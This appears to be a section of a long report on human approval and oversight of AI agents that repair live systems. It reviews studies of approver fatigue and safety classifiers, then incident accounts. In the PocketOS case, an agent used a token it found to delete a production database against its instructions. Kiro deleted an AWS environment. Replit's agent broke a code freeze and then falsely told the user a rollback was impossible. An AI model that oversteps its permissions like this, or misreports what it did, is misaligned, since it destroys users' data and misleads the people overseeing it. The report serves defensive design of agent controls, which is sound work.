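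Bainbridge writes about the rare, hard cases that the agent hands to people, whereas Google's engineers write mainly about low-level mitigation. They disagree most about whether people can handle hard cases without practising on easy ones. Casner and colleagues' results suggest a compromise in which engineers stop rehearsing individual commands but keep practising diagnosis. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) agrees with Bainbridge and restates her point as "Oversight degrades the overseer".

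### What Amazon's security engineer said

In June 2026, several news sites reported that Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security and the company's top security engineer, had declared human review of AI agents a failure. The reports are based on an interview he gave to The Register, a technology news site. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, Clubic's *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d'humains pour surveiller certaines IA* ("Why Amazon no longer wants humans to supervise certain AIs") and Hembree's (2026) *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* all credit that interview.

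Brandwine made a narrower claim than the headlines did, that people are "not terribly consistent" and that someone who has to approve agents' actions repeatedly soon does it badly. He attributed this to the *normalization of deviance*, in which people take shortcuts, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcuts become normal. He compared approvers to hospital staff who stop responding to alarms after many false ones. In the published accounts, he supports this with experience and analogy, not measurements. Anthropic's experiment, published in August, is better evidence for the same point.

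Brandwine proposes "accountability end to end", in which whoever deploys an agent remains responsible for everything it does. Each agent has its own identity, so the logs show which person it acted for. Amazon combines this with fixed bans on destructive actions, a maximum set of permissions for each agent, and narrower permissions for each task. He also recommends telling an agent why an action is forbidden. In his experience, an agent intent on deleting and recreating a database will look for another way to do it if it is told only that it lacks permission.

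Accountability may make people more careful about what they deploy, but it doesn't stop a bad fix that is already under way. The permissions have to stop it, and they have the same gaps as any other set of rules. Hembree also points out that Amazon sells agent services and profits if customers stop slowing agents down with human reviews.

Amazon still uses human approval. In March, after a series of outages, it required senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, according to Futurism's *Amazon Admits Extensive AI Use Is Wreaking Havoc on Its Core Business*, which cites the Financial Times. In *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, AWS warns that approval becomes "reflexive rather than deliberate" if every action needs it, but still wants a person to make the final decision on financial transactions and changes to valuable production data.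 Anthropic similarly recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, even though its testers caught so few dangerous commands. Both companies are relying on people to review a few important requests much better than many trivial ones.

### Fewer and better-chosen approvals

The evidence for that bet is only indirect. In Anthropic's experiment, the catch rate fell from 17% to 5%, which suggests that a long series of prompts does harm, but 17% is still poor for people who have seen only a few prompts. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual commands. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than safety. Still, people evidently engage more with a plan, so the shop might ask for one approval of a complete database repair instead of thirty approvals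 of its steps.

Yan tested two ways of reducing the number of prompts. In one group, an AI model approved eight of the 18 actions and left the other ten to the participant, including all seven that exceeded the user's request. These participants spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 seconds for those who reviewed all 18 actions, but blocked slightly fewer of the seven (53.9%). A session of about two minutes may be too short for fatigue to matter. Still, the result suggests that removing routine prompts doesn't necessarily make people better at judging the rest.

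Another group wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked only about 40% of the seven actions. They had chosen "ask" for 81% of the rules, so they still had to make most decisions when prompted, and they approved two thirds of the excessive actions they saw. Writing the rules may have made them feel protected, though Yan's experiment can't confirm this. A company that marks most kinds of fix as "ask" likewise postpones its decisions until the prompts appear.

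*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a comparison of strategies for supervising agents that operate computers. The choice of strategy had more effect on how many problematic actions people encountered than on how well they corrected them. This supports having software block as many bad fixes as possible before they reach the approver.

### Evidence beside the button

Many prompts give the approver very little information to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. One such prompt asked permission to run a setup script, which sounds routine but lets the agent run any code in the script.

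Hossain and colleagues tested what happens when the prompt contains more. Each of their four groups had 20 people and saw a different version:

| What the approver saw | Harmful requests caught | Good requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action and its details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
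| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked to the action's consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asked to send a file called report.csv. The short description gave no reason to object. The log included an earlier step in which the agent copied raw invoice rows into that file, and the linked version displayed this fact directly above the buttons.

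Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further gain from linking it could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Linking did not help with violations that depended on several intermediate steps, where each group approved 7 of 30.

The log added 22 seconds to a decision, which costs the shop about $370 during an outage. If 0.4% of database fixes are wrong, catching 67.5% of the wrong ones instead of 45% prevents about $4,500 of expected harm per database fix. Almost all of the ten-minute delay in the act-or-ask rule comes from reaching the engineer, so the shop gains little by keeping her prompt short.

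Refusals of good requests are a bigger problem when wrong fixes are rare. Suppose an approver with the log reviews 1,000 fixes, ten of which are wrong. At the rates in the table, she would catch about seven of the wrong fixes and refuse more than 120 good ones. She would probably refuse fewer good fixes if she saw fewer bad requests, but her catch rate might fall too.

A better display can also make people overconfident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three 12-person studies using an agent that operates a web browser. The final design listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but overall accuracy hardly changed, and they felt more confident when they missed an error. Many of those who accepted a wrong answer said the agent had followed a reasonable process.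 In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), by contrast, 20 people understood agents' runs and located errors better with a visual display than with ordinary logs. These experiments are too small to show which displays work best.

The source of the evidence matters too. A participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart held only two. Hossain and colleagues avoid this problem by recording what the agent's tools did and ignoring the agent's own account. For a database deletion, the list of affected databases in the prompt should come from the cloud provider, not from the agent's summary.

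Research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* suggests that people rely less on bad advice if they must decide for themselves before seeing it. Explanations can make over-reliance worse, except where checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem. For the billing rerun, the engineer could write down the total she expects before the agent shows its own. This would add delay during an outage, so it suits the slower fixes. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that prompts also show whether an action can be undone, which seems sensible but is only a recommendation so far.

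### A second reviewer

Two approvers who each catch half of the wrong fixes would together catch three quarters if their mistakes were independent. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone in a similar flight simulation. The crews missed as many unflagged events and followed as much bad advice. Training people about automation bias reduced how often they followed bad advice, but not how often they missed unflagged events. Amazon's senior sign-off may still work better than the crews did, because a senior engineer brings knowledge that the first reviewer lacks, but the accounts of it include no results.

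Software may be a better second reviewer than a person. Anthropic's classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with the 1,053 testers. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, the classifier missed 17%. In most of those misses, it detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

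The human testers added almost nothing to the classifier, catching six of the 116 dangerous commands it let through. Together they would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16, so people seem to miss much the same commands as the classifier does. A human reviewer behind such a filter is worth having only if they have information that the filter lacks, such as the card processor's status page or the shop's usual revenue for a night.

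### Planted errors

The shop can measure its own catch rate as Anthropic did, by occasionally showing the approver a harmful fix that will not run. About 100 tests would give the rate to within 10 percentage points. That many tests are practical for restarts and rollbacks, but not for a database rebuild that happens once a month, because the tests would soon outnumber the real requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that companies measure the quality of supervision instead of assuming it.

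Anthropic's experiment does not address whether planted errors also make approvers more careful, because each tester saw only one. Planted errors could plausibly help by making harmful requests less rare. They could also backfire if an engineer suspects a test and refuses a good fix during a real outage, so the company should tell engineers immediately when they catch or miss a planted error.

### Regular drills by hand

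Drills have some experimental support. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people monitor an automated engine display while they did other flight tasks. At first, participants in all groups were poor at noticing when the automation failed. Some then controlled the engine task by hand for ten minutes. After the automation resumed, they noticed more of its failures than those who had never taken over. Practicing fixes by hand may therefore help engineers judge an agent's proposed fixes, as well as do the work themselves when the agent can't.

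That experiment lasted an hour and a half and tested attention, not the long-term loss of skill. Bainbridge recommended that operators control the system by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was not possible. Google's advice that every engineer should be on call at least once or twice a quarter is also based on experience. Nobody appears to have tested how often an engineer who works alongside an agent needs to practise.

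The pilots' results suggest that a drill should begin with an unexplained fault rather than an instruction to run a given command. The shop could use the fault injectors from benchmarks such as SREGym to break a test copy of its system, switch the agent off, and time how long an engineer takes to find the cause and repair it. For billing, the engineer could recalculate a sample of invoices from the price list and compare them with the program's results. Like the benchmarks, these drills can't include faults that nobody has imagined, but they can show whether an engineer knows where to look and whether she can get into the system without the agent.

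## Production failures involving agents and automation

Real outages include faults that nobody thought to put in a drill. In the best-documented cases, agents deleted live data, conventional automation broke the systems it maintained, and engineers made a failure worse while trying to repair it. Requiring approval before the action would have helped in some cases, but in others people mainly needed a way to stop the automation or access the system.

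### Kiro and the Cost Explorer outage

In December 2025, AWS's Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on cloud services, failed for 13 hours in one of the company's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times later reported that an AI agent had played a part, citing four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises their account. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes to the system, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

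According to the newspaper, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineers also went ahead without a second person's approval, which AWS normally required.

In a published rebuttal, Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The Stack reports that the engineer was using a role (a named set of permissions) that was broader than expected. Amazon says the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand, that the outage affected no other service, and that no customer contacted the company about it. It also says that, by default, Kiro requests authorisation before every action.

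The headlines exaggerate the conflict between these accounts. In its statements, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and the newspaper's sources agree that Kiro had the engineer's permissions. The broad role allowed Kiro to delete the environment but doesn't explain why it did. An engineer with the same role might have looked for a smaller repair.

Amazon is right that permissions are the more dependable control, because a narrower role blocks the deletion no matter who or what attempts it. Its claim that the use of AI tools was a "coincidence" is harder to accept without evidence that engineers with the same permissions delete environments about as often as agents do. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its statements contain no figures.

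Amazon's rebuttal also omits what fault Kiro was trying to repair, how engineers restored the service, and whether anyone approved the deletion. The engineer may have switched off Kiro's prompts, which would have removed the approval step, or she may have approved the deletion, in which case that step failed, as it usually did for the testers in Anthropic's experiment. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention", which fits the first explanation better.

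AWS has since made peer review mandatory for production access. A second engineer might have noticed the broad role or questioned the deletion. But The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. A colleague who approves an engineer's access to production also might never see the commands her agent runs.

Cost Explorer only displays spending, so a long outage did little harm. The same mistake at the shop would cost $780,000 for thirteen hours offline at $1,000 a minute, even if engineers recovered every record. If an approver takes ten minutes and catches half of the wrong fixes, the shop's agent should request approval before this kind of deletion unless fewer than about 2.6% of these deletions are wrong.

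The Financial Times reported a second outage, involving Amazon Q Developer, another of Amazon's AI coding tools. In its rebuttal, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Earlier, it had said only that the incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements could be true if the failure was in an internal system or another part of Amazon. Little is public about what Q Developer did, so the incident is weak evidence for any particular control.

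### Bad advice in Amazon's own shop

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week of March 2026, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices. A briefing note for a meeting listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" and a "high blast radius" among the features of recent incidents, according to a Financial Times report carried by Ars Technica in *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that someone deleted the note's reference to AI before the meeting.

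Amazon replies that only one of the incidents involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed an agent's advice from an outdated wiki, and Amazon says its systems let the engineer's error spread further than it should have. Amazon also told Fortune that it had not introduced new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools, which contradicts the Financial Times' report of a senior sign-off. Somewhere between these two accounts is an internal message, obtained by CNBC, in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the retail site's infrastructure, promised "controlled friction" for changes to the site's most critical parts.

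Amazon's distinction between AI that writes bad code and AI that gives bad advice affects which controls would help, although Last Week in AWS, a commentary site, mocks it. To catch the bad advice, the engineer needed to see which page it came from and how old that page was. A gradual rollout could also have limited the damage by exposing the mistake on a small part of Amazon's site first.

### How PocketOS lost and recovered its database

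On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, published an account a little over 30 hours later. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the failure happened as follows:

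1. The agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy used for testing, when it found that a credential did not match.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk.
3. It searched for an access token, a key that lets a program give commands to the cloud provider, and found one in an unrelated file.
4. It used the token to send one delete command to the provider, Railway. The volume held the production database.

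The deletion took nine seconds. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he did not know it could also delete volumes.

The backups seemed to have disappeared too, so PocketOS restored a copy that was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer customers had no accounts in the restored database, but the payment processor was still billing them.

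Railway later recovered all the data. Its account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that Railway keeps separate disaster backups in another location, and that the delete command had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. In a post written before the recovery, Crane complained that Railway still could not tell him whether it could get the data back. A good backup existed, but for more than a day the customer could not count on it. A company that rehearses recovery with its provider can find out beforehand which backups exist and how long they take to restore.

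Railway also had an undo feature, but it didn't cover the interface the agent used. When a person deleted a volume in Railway's web dashboard, the deletion took effect after 48 hours, and they could cancel it until then. Deletions through the separate interface that programs use were immediate and final. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that interface. A team that tests its safeguards in the dashboard could easily miss a gap like this, so it should test them through the interface its agent uses.

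Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane writes that every Railway token has full power. Abdelwahab writes that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. Either way, a token that worked only in staging would have prevented this deletion, even though the agent had misunderstood what it was deleting.

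The agent also had written instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane demanded an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A language model writes such explanations afterward, so they are poor evidence of why the agent acted. The delete command, which both companies published, is much better evidence that the instructions did not stop it. Crane argues that the provider should enforce such rules and require a confirmation that an agent can't complete alone, such as one sent to a person's phone. He also suggests requiring the volume's name to be typed, but that would be a weaker check because an agent can type a name.

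Railway's recovery also had limits. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer had deleted tables from inside a live database and asked for the same kind of recovery. The reply was that the cases were very different, because PocketOS's agent had deleted a whole volume and Railway keeps snapshots for restoring deleted volumes. An undo feature for deleted volumes may therefore not recover records deleted from inside a database.

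### Replit's agent and the rollback that worked

In July 2025, an AI coding agent from Replit deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur who was trying out the agent, had put the project under a "code and action freeze" that was supposed to prevent any change to production. The agent still had the access it needed to make changes, so the freeze worked only if the agent followed it.

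When Lemkin asked whether he could get the data back, the agent told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. That was wrong. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin writes that the rollback worked. Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, states that a rollback includes database changes. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data.

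An agent could make the opposite mistake and describe a permanent deletion as reversible. This would be more dangerous because it could persuade an approver to accept the deletion. Approvers should therefore find out whether an action can be undone from the backup system or from an engineer who has tested undoing it, and people need to be able to start a rollback without the agent. Lemkin told Fortune that he now knows to challenge what an agent says about a failure.

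Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable. Replit began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its rollback system and announced a planning-only mode for the agent. Separation is the strongest of these measures because an agent that can't reach the production database can't delete it, even if it ignores its instructions.

### The outages of November 2026

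Several large organisations had outages within a week in November 2026, but officials and companies have not attributed any of them to a repair by an AI agent. According to *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026), Microsoft's email service Exchange Online was down for nearly a day, cutting off 450 million users. A router fault at the US Federal Aviation Administration led to more than 12,000 flight cancellations. United Airlines and the US National Security Agency also had technical failures.

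AI may have contributed indirectly. AI models have found thousands of software vulnerabilities in recent months, and companies are hurrying to patch them. Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, said the authorities believed that patching on a much larger scale had caused the disruptions. That is plausible for some of them, but there is little public evidence for it. Microsoft blamed two bugs in its network software, one of which had gone undetected for three months.

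The more immediate problem for approvers is the number of patches. If a team has to review three times as many with the same staff, approval fatigue is likely to get worse.

### AWS's DNS failure in October 2025

The AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 began in ordinary automation, with no language model involved. In the Northern Virginia region, it hit DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the directory that translates internet names into network addresses. AWS used two kinds of program to keep the directory up to date. A Planner drew up lists, which AWS calls plans, of the servers that should receive traffic. Three independent Enactors applied the plans, so that updates would continue if one failed.

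AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how two of the Enactors interfered with each other:

1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the current one, and started to apply it. It then ran into unusual delays.
2. In the meantime, the Planner produced many newer plans, and the second Enactor applied the newest.
3. The first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the newest plan with its old one. Its earlier check was now out of date.
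4. The second Enactor then deleted all plans that were much older than its own, including the one that had just taken effect. This removed every address for DynamoDB in the region.

The deletion also left the directory in a state that no Enactor could update, so the automation could not repair the damage it had caused. Engineers identified the DNS fault after 50 minutes and manually restored the directory by 2:25 a.m., more than two and a half hours after the outage began. Related failures continued until the following afternoon.

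An approval gate would probably not have prevented this. The automation makes such updates constantly, and an approver would have seen two routine ones. But an approved fix could go wrong in the same way as the first Enactor's update. Suppose an engineer approves a rollback at 2:00, and the agent carries it out at 2:10, after a colleague has released a security patch. The rollback made sense when the engineer approved it, but it now removes the patch. The software should therefore recheck the conditions behind an approval immediately before it acts.

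#### Switching the automation off

The outage continued after the DNS repair. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, relies on DynamoDB to keep track of its physical machines. When DynamoDB came back, the EC2 management system tried to re-register so many machines at once that requests expired before it could finish them, and it queued them again. AWS had no established procedure for this. After trying several remedies, engineers limited the incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted selected management servers, which cleared the queues. By 5:28 a.m. the system had re-registered every machine.

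An agent limited to known repairs would have had no repair to apply. A more flexible agent might have proposed restarts, but these might not have been enough without the limit on new work. The engineers had to decide what to restart, how much and in which order, and a wrong choice could have spread the failure.

Another automatic safeguard then made the damage worse. AWS's load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, remove any server that fails a health check. New servers were failing these checks because their network settings had not arrived yet, and the system also removed healthy capacity. Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m., which restored the healthy capacity, and switched it on again at 2:09 p.m. AWS also disabled the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the fault.

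In both cases, the useful manual control was a switch that turned off one piece of automation and left the rest of the service running. The shop would need a similar switch for its agent. If the agent keeps restarting processes that are slow only because the database is recovering, an engineer has to be able to stop the restarts without losing the agent's logs or the ordinary health checks. AWS is also adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove, which is similar to capping an agent's restarts.

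AI had a smaller part in the investigation. *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a summary of a talk by the AWS engineer Craig Howard, lists formal modelling and using the AI assistant Amazon Q to analyse logs among the lessons. Reading logs is much safer for an AI system than rewriting the directory, because a wrong reading changes nothing until somebody acts on it.

### How Facebook lost access to its own network

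On 4 October 2021, a command issued during routine maintenance disconnected Facebook's data centres from one another. The command was supposed to measure the available capacity of the backbone, the network that links them. An internal audit system should have blocked it but had a bug, according to Engadget's *Facebook explains how its October 4th outage started*.

An automatic safety feature then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers stop advertising themselves to the internet when they can't reach the data centres, since this usually means their own connection is faulty. This time the whole backbone was down, so all the DNS servers stopped advertising at once (Facebook, 2021). They were still working, but nobody could find them. A safeguard that protects users by removing one unhealthy location can take down the service if it removes many at once. AWS's load balancers had a similar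 flaw.

Facebook's engineers could not use their normal connection to the data centres because it ran over the failed network. Their *out-of-band* access, a separate route meant for emergencies, was also down. The loss of DNS had broken many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate. The company had to send engineers to the data centres.

Once the engineers arrived, they were delayed further by special access procedures, because Facebook had made the buildings hard to enter and the equipment hard to modify even with physical access, DatacenterDynamics reports. Santosh Janardhan, Facebook's vice-president of infrastructure, still defended these protections, arguing in CIR Magazine's *‘Maintenance error’ cause of Facebook outage* that better everyday security is worth a slower recovery from a rare failure.

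Restarting was also risky because power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged anything from electrical systems to caches. Facebook had rehearsed recovery from large outages in "storm" drills, and engineers used that experience to bring the services back gradually. The drills were more useful than the emergency network, which failed when the engineers needed it.

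#### Emergency access for the shop

The AWS outage shows that customers can lose access at the same time as their provider's engineers. For about an hour and a half, many customers had trouble signing in to the AWS console, the website they use to manage their systems. Some customers outside Northern Virginia also had problems. For almost three hours, customers could not open a support case. An engineer at the shop might therefore have found its website failing and the agent unable to act, with no way to sign in herself or open a support case.

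Emergency access has to work without the systems whose failure it is meant to cover. For the shop, this could mean a second login method that doesn't use the usual identity service, a written list of network addresses in case DNS fails, and runbooks stored outside the cloud. The engineers also need another way to talk if the company's chat system is down. These measures would let them put up a notice for customers, move to another region if they have prepared one, or check that the agent has stopped, but they can't repair a fault inside AWS.

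Facebook had an emergency route and still lost access, so the shop should test its own by blocking the normal route in a drill. Logging in through emergency access while everything else is working confirms that the password is correct, but doesn't show whether the route would work when other systems fail.

Emergency credentials also create a risk because they need enough power to repair almost anything, and PocketOS's agent did its damage with a powerful key it found in a file. The shop should keep these credentials where an engineer can reach them during an outage but the agent can't, such as on a hardware key in a safe, and alert several people whenever someone uses them. Janardhan's trade-off applies here too, because each extra barrier to reaching the credentials prolongs a real emergency.

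### Knight Capital's failed rollback

Putting an engineer in charge of a repair doesn't guarantee a better result. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million because of a faulty software release, and its own staff made the problem worse by removing the new software. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator, describes the incident. The SEC found that Knight had violated the agency's rule on market access, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

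Knight used a program called SMARS to divide customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to stock exchanges. In late July, a technician installed new code on SMARS's eight servers but missed one of them. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

The eighth server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Seven servers read the flag correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that signalled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and had not tested the function again. The eighth server therefore kept sending orders to the market even after they had been filled.

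SMARS produced about 4 million trades in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. Senior staff saw a large position building up soon after the market opened, but the monitoring tool didn't display the limits or send automatic alerts, couldn't stop the orders, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before trading began, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not act on them.

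Knight's technology team then tried to fix the problem while SMARS was still trading by uninstalling the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Orders kept arriving with the flag set, so those servers started Power Peg as well. The rollback, a type of fix that engineers usually consider safe, failed because it restored the old software while incoming orders still followed the new rules. The shop could make the same mistake by rolling back its website after the new release has begun writing orders in a format that the old version misreads.

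The SEC concludes that a simple double-check of the installation could have revealed the missed server and prevented the loss. Software could do this check by comparing the code on all eight servers. A way to stop SMARS quickly could also have helped, but Knight had no procedure for halting it when it behaved abnormally, and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

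Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute on unwanted trades. Under the act-or-ask rule, waiting ten minutes for permission to disconnect would have cost about $100 million. A mistaken stop would have cost Knight some business, but much less than that. An on-call engineer therefore needs the authority to stop such a system without asking, and an agent or a simple automatic limit might need it too.

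The act-or-ask rule also needs a small correction. It assumes that catching one of the agent's wrong fixes avoids all of the harm, but the engineer's replacement may also be wrong. If *h* is the chance of that, and her mistake does as much harm as the agent's, then the agent should act alone when

*q* < *cd* / (*r*(1 − *h*)*H*)

If engineers get one in five replacement fixes wrong, the threshold for the shop's database environment rises from 0.4% to 0.5%. Their mistakes weaken the case for approval only slightly here, because they prevent most of the harm by blocking the deletion of the database. Mistakes matter more when engineers have to invent a new repair under pressure, as Knight's team did.

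### Which controls would have helped

| Case | What could have prevented or limited it | What mattered in recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Cost Explorer, 2025 | A narrower role, or a second person reviewing the deletion | Amazon's statement gives no details |
| Amazon's retail site, 2026 | The source and age of the advice, and a gradual rollout | Few public details |
| PocketOS, 2026 | A token limited to staging, or a delayed deletion | Separate backups that the customer didn't know it could use |
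| Replit, 2025 | A production database that the agent could not reach | A rollback that the user tried despite the agent's advice |
| AWS, 2025 | A second check just before the old plan took effect | Repair by hand and switching off automation |
| Facebook, 2021 | An audit system that worked | Physical access and rehearsed restarts; the emergency network failed |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | A check of all eight servers | A way to disconnect, which was missing; the rollback added to the harm |

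The deletions most clearly support requiring approval before an action. Deleting an environment or a volume is a single, recognisable step, and a reviewer who saw the name of the production database would have had good reason to refuse. Permission limits would still have been more reliable than a reviewer, since they work at any hour and don't depend on someone reading a prompt carefully. The shop can use both, with approval reserved for the few deletions its permissions still allow.

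The AWS and Facebook outages support the case for independent access and off switches, which an approval gate cannot replace. In both outages, the failure also disrupted the tools needed to repair it. An agent would probably need the same networks, logins and directories as those tools, so a company can't rely on it as a backup when the tools fail.

A person was already involved in several of these failures. An engineer gave Kiro its permissions, another at Amazon's shop followed the agent's advice, and Knight's technicians caused and extended the fault. A company that responds to each incident by adding another approver may miss a cheaper remedy. Knight's response to an earlier incident was similarly narrow. In 2011, one of its trading desks used leftover test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC found that Knight addressed that exact problem without considering more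 broadly whether its systems could send mistaken orders.

### Why incident reports cannot supply error rates

We cannot estimate *q*, the chance that an agent's fix is wrong, from a count of such incidents unless we also know how many fixes agents attempted. Four published failures would mean an error rate of one in 2,500 if agents had carried out 10,000 comparable fixes, but one in 2.5 million if they had carried out 10 million. The companies in these cases have not published how many fixes their agents attempted.

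The count of failures is incomplete too. The Cost Explorer outage became public because employees spoke to a newspaper, and the PocketOS deletion because the company's founder wrote about it. Companies have little reason to publicise a deletion they reversed in five minutes or one an approver refused. Successful repairs are even less likely to be reported. Published cases therefore overrepresent dramatic failures relative to smaller failures and successful repairs.

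The count also depends on how incidents are classified. The Financial Times' sources describe the Cost Explorer outage as an AI failure, while Amazon calls it an access-control failure. Both descriptions are reasonable, but a database that allows one cause per incident can record only one of them. The same problem arises when an engineer follows an agent's bad advice.

Some records are also out of date or lack essential details. The machine-written summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public collection of AI incidents, reports "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data. Facebook never disclosed the command or the audit bug behind its outage, and a spokesman had nothing to add when Communications of the ACM asked about the audit tool. Accounts of AWS's DNS failure differ slightly. The company's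 report describes a race between two Enactors, while the summary of Howard's talk mentions three.

A company can calculate a more useful rate from its own records by logging every restart, rollback and deletion, whether by an agent or an engineer, and noting which ones caused harm. It would have to compare similar incidents, because agents that handle only the easy ones will look better than the engineers who handle the rest. Amazon presumably has the records to make this comparison, and publishing it would do more to settle the argument over Kiro than another statement about who was to blame.

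Incident reports are more useful for designing tests. The shop could leave a powerful but harmless token in an unrelated file on a test copy, give its agent a mismatched credential, and see whether the agent uses the token to delete something. It could also ask an engineer to recover a database after the agent has wrongly told her that recovery is impossible. One bad result would justify changing the permissions or the procedure, but a handful of good results would provide little evidence about a 0.4% error rate.

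## What Google, Amazon and Microsoft let their agents do

Google, Amazon and Microsoft have far better records of their agents' repairs than outsiders can compile from incident reports. All three have described agents that work on live systems, and Amazon and Microsoft also sell such agents. Google and Microsoft let some of their agents repair faults without approval, but Amazon's operations agent needs approval for every change it makes to a customer's cloud account. None of the published accounts gives both how many repairs the agents attempted and how many did harm.

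### One fix through Google's system

Suppose a cell (a group of machines) starts returning errors, and draining its traffic to other cells would end the harm. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe how AI Operator, Google's incident-response agent, would handle this together with Actus, the gateway through which it makes changes to production:

1. AI Alert, a separate set of agents that can only read data, intercepts the alert. It has about two minutes to collect measurements, logs, recent changes and similar past incidents.
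2. AI Operator runs several investigations in parallel, identifies a likely cause and proposes a drain.
3. Actus gives AI Operator a list of the tools it may use, fills in the details of the request and turns it into a concrete plan.
4. Actus does a dry run, checks that an open incident justifies the action, and looks for other actions under way that might conflict with it. Software with fixed rules also checks that the other cells have room for the traffic.
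5. If AI Operator has authority to act alone and nothing looks unusual, Actus carries out the drain. If the risk score is high or production is in an abnormal state, Actus sends the request to an engineer for approval.
6. Actus checks whether the drain went through. AI Operator then waits for a set time. If the alert has cleared, its work is finished, and if not, it investigates again and proposes another fix.

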